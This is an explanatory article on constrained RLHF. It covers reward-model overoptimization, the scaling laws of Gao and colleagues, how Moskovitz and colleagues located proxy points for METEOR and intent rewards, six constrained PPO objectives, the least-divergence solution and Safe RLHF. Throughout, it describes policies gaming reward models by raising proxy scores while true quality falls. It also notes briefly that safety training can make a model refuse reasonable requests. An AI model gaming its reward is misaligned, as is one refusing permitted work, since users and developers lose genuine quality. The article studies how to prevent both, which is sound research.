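# Constrained optimization for RLHF with several reward models: limiting how far each reward is raised

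## Reward models, combined rewards and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The score is only a proxy for quality, and if training raises it far enough, a higher score no longer means a better answer. Developers often add together the scores of several reward models, each covering a different aspect of a good answer, which makes it harder to see when this happens. Constrained RLHF gives each reward model a target value and trains the language model to reach the targets, whereas ordinary training raises the total without limit.

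### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the usual pipeline into three stages. In the first, a pretrained model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. The result is the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses actions, and here that is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

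Next comes the reward model. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. This is easier than writing a good answer, and it works for qualities such as tone, where no single answer is the correct one. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, and developers fit that number to the annotators' choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance that someone prefers response A to response B depend on the difference between their rewards:

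P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A reward difference of 0 gives even odds, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 percent. Since only differences enter the formula, adding ten to every reward would fit the data equally well. A raw score of 3.1 therefore means nothing by itself, which makes it harder to choose the score at which a reward is high enough. Other rewards are automatic metrics, such as word overlap with a reference answer, and they work with the same training methods.

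In the last stage, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the dominant algorithm in early large-scale systems, compares each reward with the value function, a learned estimate of the policy's average reward. It also clips the update, so that changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction (often 20 percent) in one step brings no further benefit. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Any factor common to the whole group cancels, which designers can overlook. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) added a consistency bonus that doubled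 the reward of every correct answer in some groups, and they report that the normalization removed practically all of its effect.

Nothing so far keeps the policy close to sensible language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy, and the goal of training becomes

maximize E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response from the policy π, π₀ the reference policy and τ a positive coefficient. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy puts weight on responses that the reference policy would hardly ever give. Many implementations adjust the coefficient during the run to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

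The penalized problem has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). A limitation of the KL penalty is therefore that a higher score always makes a response more probable, however high the score already is. The parameter τ only controls the size of the increase.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the reward score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy does raise the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. His examples are long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and rare tokens that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model. He also reproduces a 2022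 measurement by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped transferring to the other one.

Tracing the whole curve takes far more human quality judgments than anyone can afford to buy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimized against the smaller models while recording the gold score.

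They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, mostly with the KL penalty switched off. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training at all: the policy generates n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Either way the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the small model's score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that two short formulas described the gold score R, counted from the initial policy's average:

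best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is lost at twice the peak distance in best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance in reinforcement learning. Both curves are fits to data, with no theoretical derivation. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start, as the authors point out. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then matched data up to n = 60,000.

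Well-behaved random noise in the reward model, unrelated to quality, would not explain why quality falls instead of leveling off. Picking high-scoring responses would still pick better ones on average, so the gold score would rise by less than the reward model's score but never turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to optimization moving the policy toward responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where regularities in the training data no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model favors length, even at lengths where more text no longer helps. On this reading, β reflects how robust the reward model is, and it did shrink smoothly as reward models grew.

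The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early, although the authors suspect that this result is sensitive to hyperparameters. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method does not indicate a safe distance for the other. The experiment used a gold model in place of human annotators, so it leaves out the errors that people make when they sometimes choose answers that merely look right.

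Later studies found the same rise and fall, including in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the trusted evaluation and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO-type methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) summarize a study by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on fresh feedback as the policy changed slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

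Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of more preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each reward model. This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest reward model (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the finding that more data raises the peak slowly. Their theory also predicts that the safe KL budget grows like log M, so going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would roughly double it. However, the experiments only selected among or reweighted sampled responses, and nobody has yet tested the rule in reinforcement learning.

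A KL limit chosen for one model also may not be reliable for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimized badly at divergences that policies of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters passed through without immediately collapsing. Gao and colleagues, however, saw policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peak at almost the same divergence. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the training objective in the 2025 paper had no reference policy.

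Test accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write stories with an online form of DPO. The reward models were language models that judged which of two stories was better. At every model size, judges that wrote out their reasoning first agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed test set more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet policies trained with the immediate judges reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. With one reasoning judge, the policy rose to 803 Elo points (a rating computed from pairwise wins) under the gold evaluator and then fell to 501, by which point a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the same judge was at 542. The gold evaluator is itself a model fitted to Reddit votes, and a small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive, so the ranking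 of the two kinds of judge may not hold in other settings. The results are still a reason for caution when choosing a reward model by its test accuracy or relying on an accurate one throughout a long run.

### Several rewards in one sum

A good answer has to be several things at once, and one score blurs them. With separate reward models for, say, helpfulness and safety, developers get a finer picture of what the policy is doing, and they can retrain or replace one model without touching the others. The algorithm still needs a single number, so the usual practice is to fix a weight for each reward and add. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, the central paper on the constrained approach, work with a small case. GPT-2 learns to write the next line of an everyday conversation, and the composite reward is

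r = α_met · r_met + α_int · r_int

where r_met is METEOR, a metric that compares the wording with a reference reply, and r_int is 1 if a classifier assigns the reply the same intent as the reference (a question, for example, or a piece of information) and 0 otherwise.

The two rewards have different units and ranges, so there is no natural way to convert one into the other. In practice, developers train with various weights and keep whichever set does best. Moskovitz and colleagues allowed their ordinary PPO baseline ten runs to find good weights for two rewards. A grid of five values for each of four weights has 625 combinations.

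Weights found this way also suit only one length of training. A larger weight makes its reward rise faster, so the search in effect sets the rates at which the rewards rise so that they reach a good combination of values when the run ends. If training continues, the rewards keep rising past those values.

The weighted sum does not show how each reward is changing. In the paper's baseline, the weights were 1.0 for intent and 0.5 for METEOR, so if average intent rises by 0.02 while METEOR drops by 0.04, the sum stays the same. A steadily rising sum is no more informative, because both rewards may be improving within the range where they track quality, or one may have stalled while the other has risen far past that range. The problem is worse when rewards conflict, as safety and helpfulness do when the safe reply is a refusal.

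The obvious remedy for overoptimization is to check the policy against fresh human ratings periodically and stop training when they decline. That is expensive but workable for one reward. It stops working with two, because each reward has its own value beyond which raising it further lowers the trusted evaluation (Moskovitz and colleagues call this the proxy point), and training need not reach both values at the same time. If one reward reaches its proxy point after 40,000 steps and the other after 100,000, stopping at 40,000 loses most of the second reward's benefit, stopping at 100,000 adds 60,000 steps of harm from the first, and stopping in between causes some of each loss. Reweighting could in principle make the two coincide, but finding the right weights would take the same trial-and-error search, now with a harder goal. A KL penalty does not help either if it works like early stopping,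 as Gao and colleagues found, because it limits how far the policy moves in total, regardless of which reward moved it.

The constrained method gives each reward model a target, ideally the value at which it stops being a good guide to quality. Training raises each reward to its target and holds it there while the others reach theirs. The weights change during training, increasing for rewards below their targets and decreasing for those that have reached them. Developers therefore don't have to guess the right mixture beforehand, and the mixture need not become wrong if training runs longer. They do have to set the targets, which requires at least some access to the trusted evaluation.

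## Finding where each reward stops tracking quality

A reward's proxy point is the value past which the trusted evaluation falls as the reward rises. To find it, developers train a policy on the reward, record the policy's average reward and trusted evaluation at intervals, and plot the evaluation against the reward. If the curve rises and then falls, the proxy point is the reward value at the peak. Because this value is an average over many responses, it can't be used to grade a single response. For example, an intent reward that is always 0 or 1 can have a proxy point of 0.48, which no single response can score.

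### The dialogue experiment

Moskovitz and colleagues measured proxy points in a single setting, a case study that fitted their computing budget. The data come from DailyDialog, which contains transcripts of conversations between people. With a context of five utterances, the dataset has about 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, generates the replies, sampling each token from the 20 most likely.

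The rewards are METEOR and the intent match from the composite reward above. METEOR gives credit for synonyms and similar phrasing as well as identical words. The intent classifier is RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, fine-tuned to sort utterances into categories such as informing, questioning or directing. Each reply earns an intent reward of 1 or 0, so the average is the share of replies whose intent matches the reference's. The two rewards are likely to be correlated, since a reply that repeats most of the reference's words will usually have the same intent.

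In place of human ratings, the trusted evaluation is an average of six other automatic metrics:

evaluation score = ½ · [(SacreBLEU + ROUGE-2 + BLEU)/3 + (unique-3 + vocabulary size + maximum length)/3]

The first three metrics are lexical and measure how many word sequences the reply shares with the reference. The other three measure the diversity of the text through its distinct three-word sequences, its vocabulary and the length of its longest reply. Moskovitz and colleagues rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 over the range they saw in their single-reward training runs, then averaged the results.

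The researchers designed this score to show overoptimization by rising and then falling as either reward increased. They say they did not try to model human preferences. Because the rise and fall was intended, it is not a finding about METEOR or intent classifiers. The experiment can test whether developers are able to locate an existing peak and train a policy to reach it, but not whether people would like the replies.

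The details of the score matter for the same reason. BLEU and SacreBLEU are two implementations of one metric, so that metric makes up a third of the total. The rescaling also gives small raw differences a large influence. In the paper's later runs, raw BLEU stayed between roughly 0.002 and 0.004, yet it counts as much as any other component. *RL4LMs*, the AllenAI library that supplied the metrics, lists METEOR in the same group as ROUGE, BLEU and SacreBLEU. Training on METEOR therefore optimizes something similar to the lexical half of the evaluation, and the peak could lie elsewhere if human raters judged the outputs.

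Sample replies in the paper show the gap. In one conversation, a speaker says they really wanted to get into New York University but were rejected. A reply asking whether something had happened to the speaker has an evaluation score of 0.62, while an incoherent reply about the place not being big enough to be a professor has a score of 0.66. These scores are only illustrative, because vocabulary size hardly applies to one line of dialogue, but few people would rank the incoherent reply higher.

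### From ten runs to one pair of targets

Moskovitz and colleagues first ran PPO on one reward at a time, with five runs on METEOR and five on intent. They left out the KL penalty, which was the main thing that might have stopped a run before its peak. By default, they recorded the evaluation score and the averages of both rewards 20 times during each run, including the reward the policy wasn't training on.

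In both sets of runs, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the trained reward increased, and it did the same when plotted against the KL divergence. Each set therefore gave its own proxy point, which a developer would find by studying the rewards separately.

To find a joint proxy point, they pooled the measurements from all ten runs, giving about 200 points, each with two rewards and an evaluation score. They then used least squares to fit a degree-10 polynomial surface that predicts the score from the two rewards. Such a polynomial can take extreme values where there is no data, so they estimated the density of measurements across the plane with a Gaussian kernel (a smoothed count of nearby points) and hid the surface wherever the density fell below a cutoff.

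The last step was to take the highest remaining point. They tried both a numerical optimizer and reading the maximum off the plotting grid. The results hardly differed, so they kept the simpler grid method. The resulting targets were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, meaning just under half of the replies should match the reference's intent.

The same method extends to any number of rewards by training on each one alone, logging all of them, fitting a function from the rewards to the evaluation, and maximizing that function. However, more rewards require more runs, and the measurements become sparser as dimensions are added.

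### Why separate measurements give the wrong targets

The joint maximum did not coincide with the two single-reward proxy points. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two rewards, a and b, both start at 0 and that

quality = 4a + 4b − a² − b² − ab

Raising either reward improves quality at first but lowers it once the reward is too high. The term −ab means that the two rewards partly overlap, so the higher one is, the less a policy gains from raising the other.

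If training on a alone raises b half as fast, so that b = a/2, the formula gives quality = 6a − 1.75a², which peaks at a = 12/7, or about 1.71. The formula is symmetric in a and b, so if training on b alone raises a half as fast, quality peaks at b = 12/7. A developer who uses both numbers as targets ends up at a = b = 12/7, where quality is 4.90, below the maximum of 5.33 at a = b = 4/3.

Combining the separately measured targets gives lower quality than even training on a alone and stopping when quality peaks at 5.14. At that peak, b is only 0.86. The combined targets keep a at the value that was right for b = 0.86 but double b.

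The two causes are that training on a also moves b, and that a and b overlap in quality (the −ab term). The table shows the results with each removed in turn.

| Overlap term −ab | Rise in the untrained reward | Peak in each single-reward run | Quality with both rewards at that value | Joint optimum | Quality at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | half as fast | 1.71 | 4.90 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
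| yes | none | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| no | half as fast | 2.40 | 7.68 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| no | none | 2.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

Either cause alone is enough to misplace the targets. Without the overlap term, the single-reward run goes past the best value of a because b is still improving and makes up for the loss. With the overlap term but no joint movement, the run gives the best value of a for a policy that has no b. In this example, measuring the rewards separately is reliable only when both causes are absent or when the two rewards happen to rise in exactly the proportion of the joint optimum.

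Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift in their experiment to correlation between the rewards. That is plausible, given how much METEOR and intent have in common, but they did not vary the correlation while holding everything else fixed, so the experiment does not isolate its effect. The second row of the table also shows that a shift can occur with no correlation during training. The cause matters little for choosing targets, because the remedy is to measure the rewards together in either case. In their later comparison, policies trained to the joint targets scored higher than policies trained to the separate ones.

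### What else moves a proxy point

A reward model's proxy point depends on the other rewards used with it, so its developers can't publish a single value along with its test accuracy. Adding, removing or retraining a second reward changes the target for the first, because the best value of a depends on b, as the example shows.

The point where a reward stops tracking quality also depends on the starting model. Suppose b starts at 1 instead of 0 because the reference policy is already good at what b measures, and everything else stays the same. A run on a alone then peaks at 8/7, about 1.14, instead of 1.71. The old target would now take the policy well past the peak, even though the reward and the definition of quality are unchanged. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) offers some experimental evidence that the starting policy matters. In simulations of several rounds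 of RLHF, scored by a gold-standard reward model, restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice but left less room for optimization.

The point where a reward stops tracking quality also depends on the proportions in which the rewards rise during training. If training on a left b at 0, quality would peak at a = 2, but if b rose as fast as a, quality would peak at a = 4/3. A different algorithm, prompt mix or KL penalty could change these proportions even if the reward models stayed the same. Retraining a reward model on more preference data can also move its proxy point, since Aouad and colleagues found that more data lets a policy go further before quality declines.

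A useful proxy point may not exist. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports only that performance "often" regresses after its initial improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among responses at inference time, where the possible patterns also include steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A reward that equals true quality plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so quality does not peak and then fall as selection by that score gets stronger.

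The more dangerous case is when quality declines from the start of training, and *Better Call Reward* (2026) appears to contain an example. The paper trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO and tested early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy fell from 50 to 33 percent. The sample is small, but in a before-and-after comparison on 320 examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Accuracy may have peaked before step 15, but any reward target above −0.350 would have made the model worse. The KL divergence at step 45 was still below 0.01, so an ordinary limit on divergence would probably not have stopped the run in time.

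### A maximum that no run reached

The targets of 0.23 and 0.48 are the coordinates of the highest point on a fitted surface. None of the ten runs passed through that point, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge, so they chose the targets without having evaluated a policy with those two average rewards.

The surface is less reliable away from the measurements. Each run traces a path through the plane of METEOR and intent, and the five runs on one reward are likely to follow similar paths. If so, the data form two bands, and the polynomial only interpolates between them. Hiding regions with few measurements reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the result depends on the kernel width and the cutoff. The paper describes the procedure as "purely heuristic" and says others could probably improve it considerably.

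A degree-10 polynomial is also very flexible. If it includes every combination of powers up to a total of ten, it has 66 coefficients, fitted to about 200 measurements, many of them from successive checkpoints of the same run. Flexible polynomials tend to swing most near the edges of their data, and the METEOR target is close to an edge, since average METEOR ranged only from about 0.18 to 0.23 in the runs that trained on it. Taking the maximum of the fit makes these errors worse, because the maximum is more likely to fall where the fit is too high than where it is too low.

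The surface also treats the evaluation score as a function of two averages, but many different policies can have an average METEOR of 0.23 and match the intent 48 percent of the time, including some that vary their wording and some that repeat a few stock lines. More measurements along the same paths would not solve this problem. The measured policies were trained to raise one reward with no KL penalty. Constrained training raises both rewards, and its main versions also keep the policy as close to the reference policy as the targets allow, so it can reach the same two averages with a different policy and a different evaluation score. The constrained policy may well score higher, but we cannot predict the difference from the surface.

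Moskovitz and colleagues refitted the surface with fewer measurements, using 10 and then 5 evaluations per run, and the maximum stayed in the same region of high METEOR and high intent. This gives some reassurance about the general location of the maximum, but less about the exact targets. With 5 evaluations per run there are only about 50 measurements for 66 coefficients, so many different surfaces would fit the data equally well, and the result depends on which one the software returns. All three fits also used the same ten runs, so they do not show how far the maximum would move if someone repeated the training with new random seeds.

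## Floors, ceilings and exact targets: ways to write the constraint

To train a policy with targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, a developer must decide whether the averages should be at least, at most or exactly these values, and what training should maximize or minimize subject to those constraints. Different choices can produce different policies from the same two targets.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

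Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode. If the reward model scores only finished responses, the value is the policy's average score, apart from a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less.

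A constrained Markov decision process adds more rewards r₁, …, r_N, each with a threshold θᵢ. The problem becomes

maximize v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, N

where v₀ is the policy's value under the main reward and vᵢ its value under the i-th constrained reward. As written, each threshold is a floor. Reversing the inequality turns it into a ceiling, and an equals sign makes it an exact target.

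Because the constraints apply to averages, a high score on one response can make up for a low score on another. Some requirements can only be met on average. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network in which interference prevents any single power allocation from giving all users the data rate they need. Alternating between allocations can still give every user that rate on average. The drawback for language models is that a constraint on the average doesn't limit the score of any individual response.

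### Six training objectives

Moskovitz and colleagues compare six objectives, all of which they optimize with PPO. The weighted sum in the table is the composite reward with fixed weights.

| Method | Objective | Constraint | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without KL | maximize the weighted sum | none | raise the rewards |
| PPO | maximize the weighted sum | KL at or below a limit | raise the rewards but stay near the reference policy |
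| PPO-SAT | minimize the weighted squared distance from the targets | none besides the targets in the objective | find any policy that reaches the targets |
| μ-PPO | minimize KL | every reward at or above its target | make the rewards high enough with the least change |
| All-PPO | maximize the weighted sum | every reward at or below its target | raise the rewards, but not too far |
| ξ-PPO | minimize KL | every reward equal to its target | reach the targets with the least change |

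The letters μ and ξ are the paper's symbols for the Lagrange multipliers of floors and of exact targets.

Ordinary PPO with an adjustable KL coefficient is already a constrained method, since it maximizes reward while limiting the KL divergence. The coefficient acts like a Lagrange multiplier, rising when the divergence is above its limit (0.5 in the dialogue experiment) and falling when it is below. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO instead set fixed requirements for the rewards and minimize the divergence.

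PPO-SAT replaces the composite reward with −Σ αᵢ(rᵢ − θᵢ)². The developer still has to choose the weights αᵢ, which was one of the problems the targets were supposed to solve. If training applies the formula to each response separately, it penalizes variation in the scores as well as a wrong average, because the average squared distance from the target equals the squared distance of the average score plus the variance. For example, with an intent target of 0.48, a reply that matches the intent scores 1 and has a squared distance of 0.52² = 0.27. A reply that doesn't match scores 0 and has a squared distance of 0.48² = 0.23, so the intent term is highest when no reply matches.

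All-PPO looks like the most direct way to write "raise each reward, but only up to its proxy point". If some policy can reach all the ceilings at once, it has the highest weighted sum the constraints allow, so every reward ends at its ceiling whatever the positive weights, and the ceilings amount to exact targets. At that solution, each multiplier has to cancel the fixed weight on its reward, because otherwise changing the policy to move that reward up or down would improve the objective. The reward terms then no longer favor one policy over another, and only an additional KL penalty can. Moskovitz and colleagues call objectives of this kind "paradoxical" and associate them with unstable training.

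The choice between floors and exact targets depends on what should happen after a reward reaches its target. With a floor, training can reduce the weight on that reward to zero and restore it only if the average reward drops below the floor. This is simpler, but the reward may keep rising past its proxy point as training raises the other rewards. With an exact target, the weight keeps changing to keep the reward at its target, and the weight can become negative.

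### Why KL divergence can be the main objective

Once every reward has a target, no reward is left to maximize, and many policies may have the same average rewards, so training needs another way to choose among them. Moskovitz and colleagues use a reward of −log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) for each token a that the policy adds to the text s. Summed over a response and averaged over responses, this is the negative KL divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π₀. Maximizing it keeps the policy as close to the reference policy as the targets allow. Without the targets, this objective would leave the reference policy unchanged.

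The idea comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared KL divergence to a resource that a policy uses up to gain reward. If reward models become less reliable as responses move away from their training data, it makes sense to keep the divergence as small as the targets allow. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) minimize the same divergence because open-ended writing has no reference answers to compare with, which makes the pretrained model the best available standard of fluency. They also point out that a policy that puts all its probability on a few texts typically diverges a lot from the original model, so minimizing KL helps to preserve variety. The drawback is that the policy also keeps any fault of the reference policy that none of the rewards measures.

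### The solution with the least divergence

The least-KL problem has an exact solution, and deriving it takes only a few lines. Consider one prompt, and for any numbers λ₁, …, λ_N define the policy

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(Σ λᵢrᵢ(y)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its rewards. Taking logarithms gives log(π_λ/π₀) = Σ λᵢrᵢ − log Z. For any policy π, it follows that

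KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ π_λ) + Σ λᵢE_π[rᵢ] − log Z

All policies that meet the exact targets have E_π[rᵢ] = θᵢ, so the sum in the middle is the same for all of them, and log Z does not depend on π. Their divergences therefore differ only in the term KL(π ‖ π_λ), which is zero when π = π_λ and positive otherwise. So if some choice of the λᵢ makes π_λ meet the targets, no other policy meets them with as little divergence.

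With many prompts, the targets apply to averages over all of them. The same λᵢ then appear for every prompt, and each prompt has its own constant Z(x). The λᵢ are the Lagrange multipliers, and their signs depend on the type of constraint:

- A floor has a multiplier of zero or more, and exactly zero if the reward ends above the floor.
- A ceiling has a multiplier of zero or less, and exactly zero if the reward ends below the ceiling.
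- An exact target can have a multiplier of either sign.

Khalifa and colleagues applied this result from information geometry to language models in 2020. In their example, every text has to be about sports and half of the texts have to mention a female character. A finite multiplier is enough for the second requirement, but the first needs an infinite one, because a finite multiplier can lower the probability of an off-topic text but never make it zero. Whatever the multipliers, the formula also gives zero probability to any text that has zero probability under the reference policy.

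The solution has the same form as the optimum of ordinary KL-penalized training, where a composite reward Σ αᵢrᵢ puts Σ (αᵢ/τ)rᵢ in the exponent. Fixed weights αᵢ = τλᵢ therefore give exactly the same policy as the least-KL constraints, so the constraints make no new policy available. They are useful because the designer can specify the average rewards that training should produce, instead of weights whose effect is hard to predict, and solving the constrained problem then gives the weights.

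This equivalence holds for the ideal optimum and requires the KL term, which makes the best policy unique for each set of weights. In All-PPO without a KL penalty, the weights at the solution cancel to zero, so fixing them there would leave nothing to train on. A finite PPO run may also reach a different policy with fixed weights than with changing ones. Moskovitz and colleagues note that, for constrained problems in general, training with the multipliers fixed at their optimal values is not guaranteed to converge to the solution.

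### A worked example with two overlapping rewards

Suppose each of two rewards is either 1 or 0 for each response. Under the reference policy, both are 1 with probability 0.4, only reward 1 is 1 with probability 0.1, only reward 2 is 1 with probability 0.1, and both are 0 with probability 0.4. Each reward then averages 0.5, and the two agree on 80 percent of responses.

If reward 2 is left out of the exponent, the formula multiplies the probability of every response that satisfies reward 1 by the same factor, relative to the other responses. Raising the average of reward 1 from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the odds of satisfying it from 1:1 to 4:1, so the factor is 4 and the multiplier is log 4, or about 1.39. Proportions within each group stay the same, so reward 2 is still satisfied by 80 percent of the responses that satisfy reward 1 and 20 percent of the others. The average of reward 2 therefore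 rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, although training put no weight on it.

If reward 2 has a floor of 0.6, this policy already meets it. The multiplier on reward 2 is zero and the overshoot stays.

An exact target of 0.6 requires the policy to bring reward 2 back down while holding reward 1 at 0.8. Let p₁₁ be the probability that a response satisfies both rewards, p₁₀ reward 1 only, p₀₁ reward 2 only and p₀₀ neither. The ratio p₁₁p₀₀/(p₁₀p₀₁) stays at its reference value of 16 for any multipliers, because the exponential factors cancel. The two averages give p₁₀ = 0.8 − p₁₁, p₀₁ = 0.6 − p₁₁ and p₀₀ = p₁₁ − 0.4. Substituting these into the ratio gives a quadratic equation whose only valid solution is p₁₁ ≈ 0.573. The multipliers are then about 1.66 for reward 1 and −0.46 for reward 2.

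The table adds a third case, in which the target for reward 2 is higher than the 0.68 it reaches without any weight.

| Requirement | λ₁ | λ₂ | Both | Only 1 | Only 2 | Neither | Average of reward 2 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference policy) | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.50 | 0 |
| floors of 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.68 | 0.193 |
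| exact targets of 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.66 | −0.46 | 0.573 | 0.227 | 0.027 | 0.173 | 0.60 | 0.212 |
| floors of 0.8 and 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.693 | 0.107 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.75 | 0.209 |

Reward 1 averages 0.8 in all three constrained cases, but its weight ranges from 1.10 to 1.66 depending on the constraint on reward 2. A developer adjusting weights by hand would have to change both weights whenever one target changed. Searching only positive weights would also miss the policy with exact targets of 0.8 for reward 1 and 0.6 for reward 2. With reward 1 at 0.8, any positive weight on reward 2 raises reward 2's average above 0.68, so reaching 0.6 requires a negative weight, which few people would think to try on a quality they want.

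Removing the overshoot requires about 10 percent more divergence. The share of the policy's responses that satisfy both rewards also falls from 64 to 57 percent, while the share that satisfy only reward 1 rises from 16 to 23 percent. This is an improvement only if an average above 0.6 on reward 2 goes with worse quality. If reward 2 is still reliable at 0.68, the exact target lowers the share of good responses, and a floor is the better choice.

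The negative weight also penalizes responses that satisfy reward 2 legitimately as much as any that do so by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, if their scores on reward 2 are the same, because the exponential factor depends only on the score. Among responses with the same scores on every reward, the solution keeps the reference policy's proportion of legitimate to exploitative responses. An exact target therefore limits how often the policy satisfies reward 2 without singling out the exploitative responses.

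### Safety requirements

A target for METEOR marks the limit of a metric's usefulness, but constraints can also express something that people want for its own sake. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train one reward model r for helpfulness and a separate cost model c for harmfulness. They then

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ −d

where d is a safety margin. They set it to 0 in their first round of training and to 3 in the next two, which required the average cost to be well below zero.

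Raising a reward past its proxy point lowers quality, but lowering the average cost further below its bound does no harm, except that the model may become less helpful, for example by refusing reasonable requests. An exact target for cost would be a mistake, because it could make a policy that is safer than required more harmful. Safe RLHF sets no target for helpfulness, so its constraint doesn't stop the policy from overoptimizing the helpfulness model. Dai and colleagues also use a KL penalty, which has to limit that overoptimization instead.

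The cost bound is easier to choose than a proxy point. A cost model trained only on preference comparisons would have no meaningful zero, so Dai and colleagues had annotators label each response as safe or harmful as well as rank it. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. An extra term in the cost model's training loss pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Because zero separates the two labels, developers can set a bound without searching for the point where a trusted evaluation peaks.

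That border is only as accurate as the cost model. The model classified about 96 percent of test responses correctly in the first round and about 85 percent in the later two, after researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, without the rankings, harmlessness improved much less.

Safe RLHF reports three rounds of training that started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model. The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Elo ratings based on human judgments rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Each round included new annotations and newly trained reward and cost models, so these gains cannot be credited to the constraint alone.

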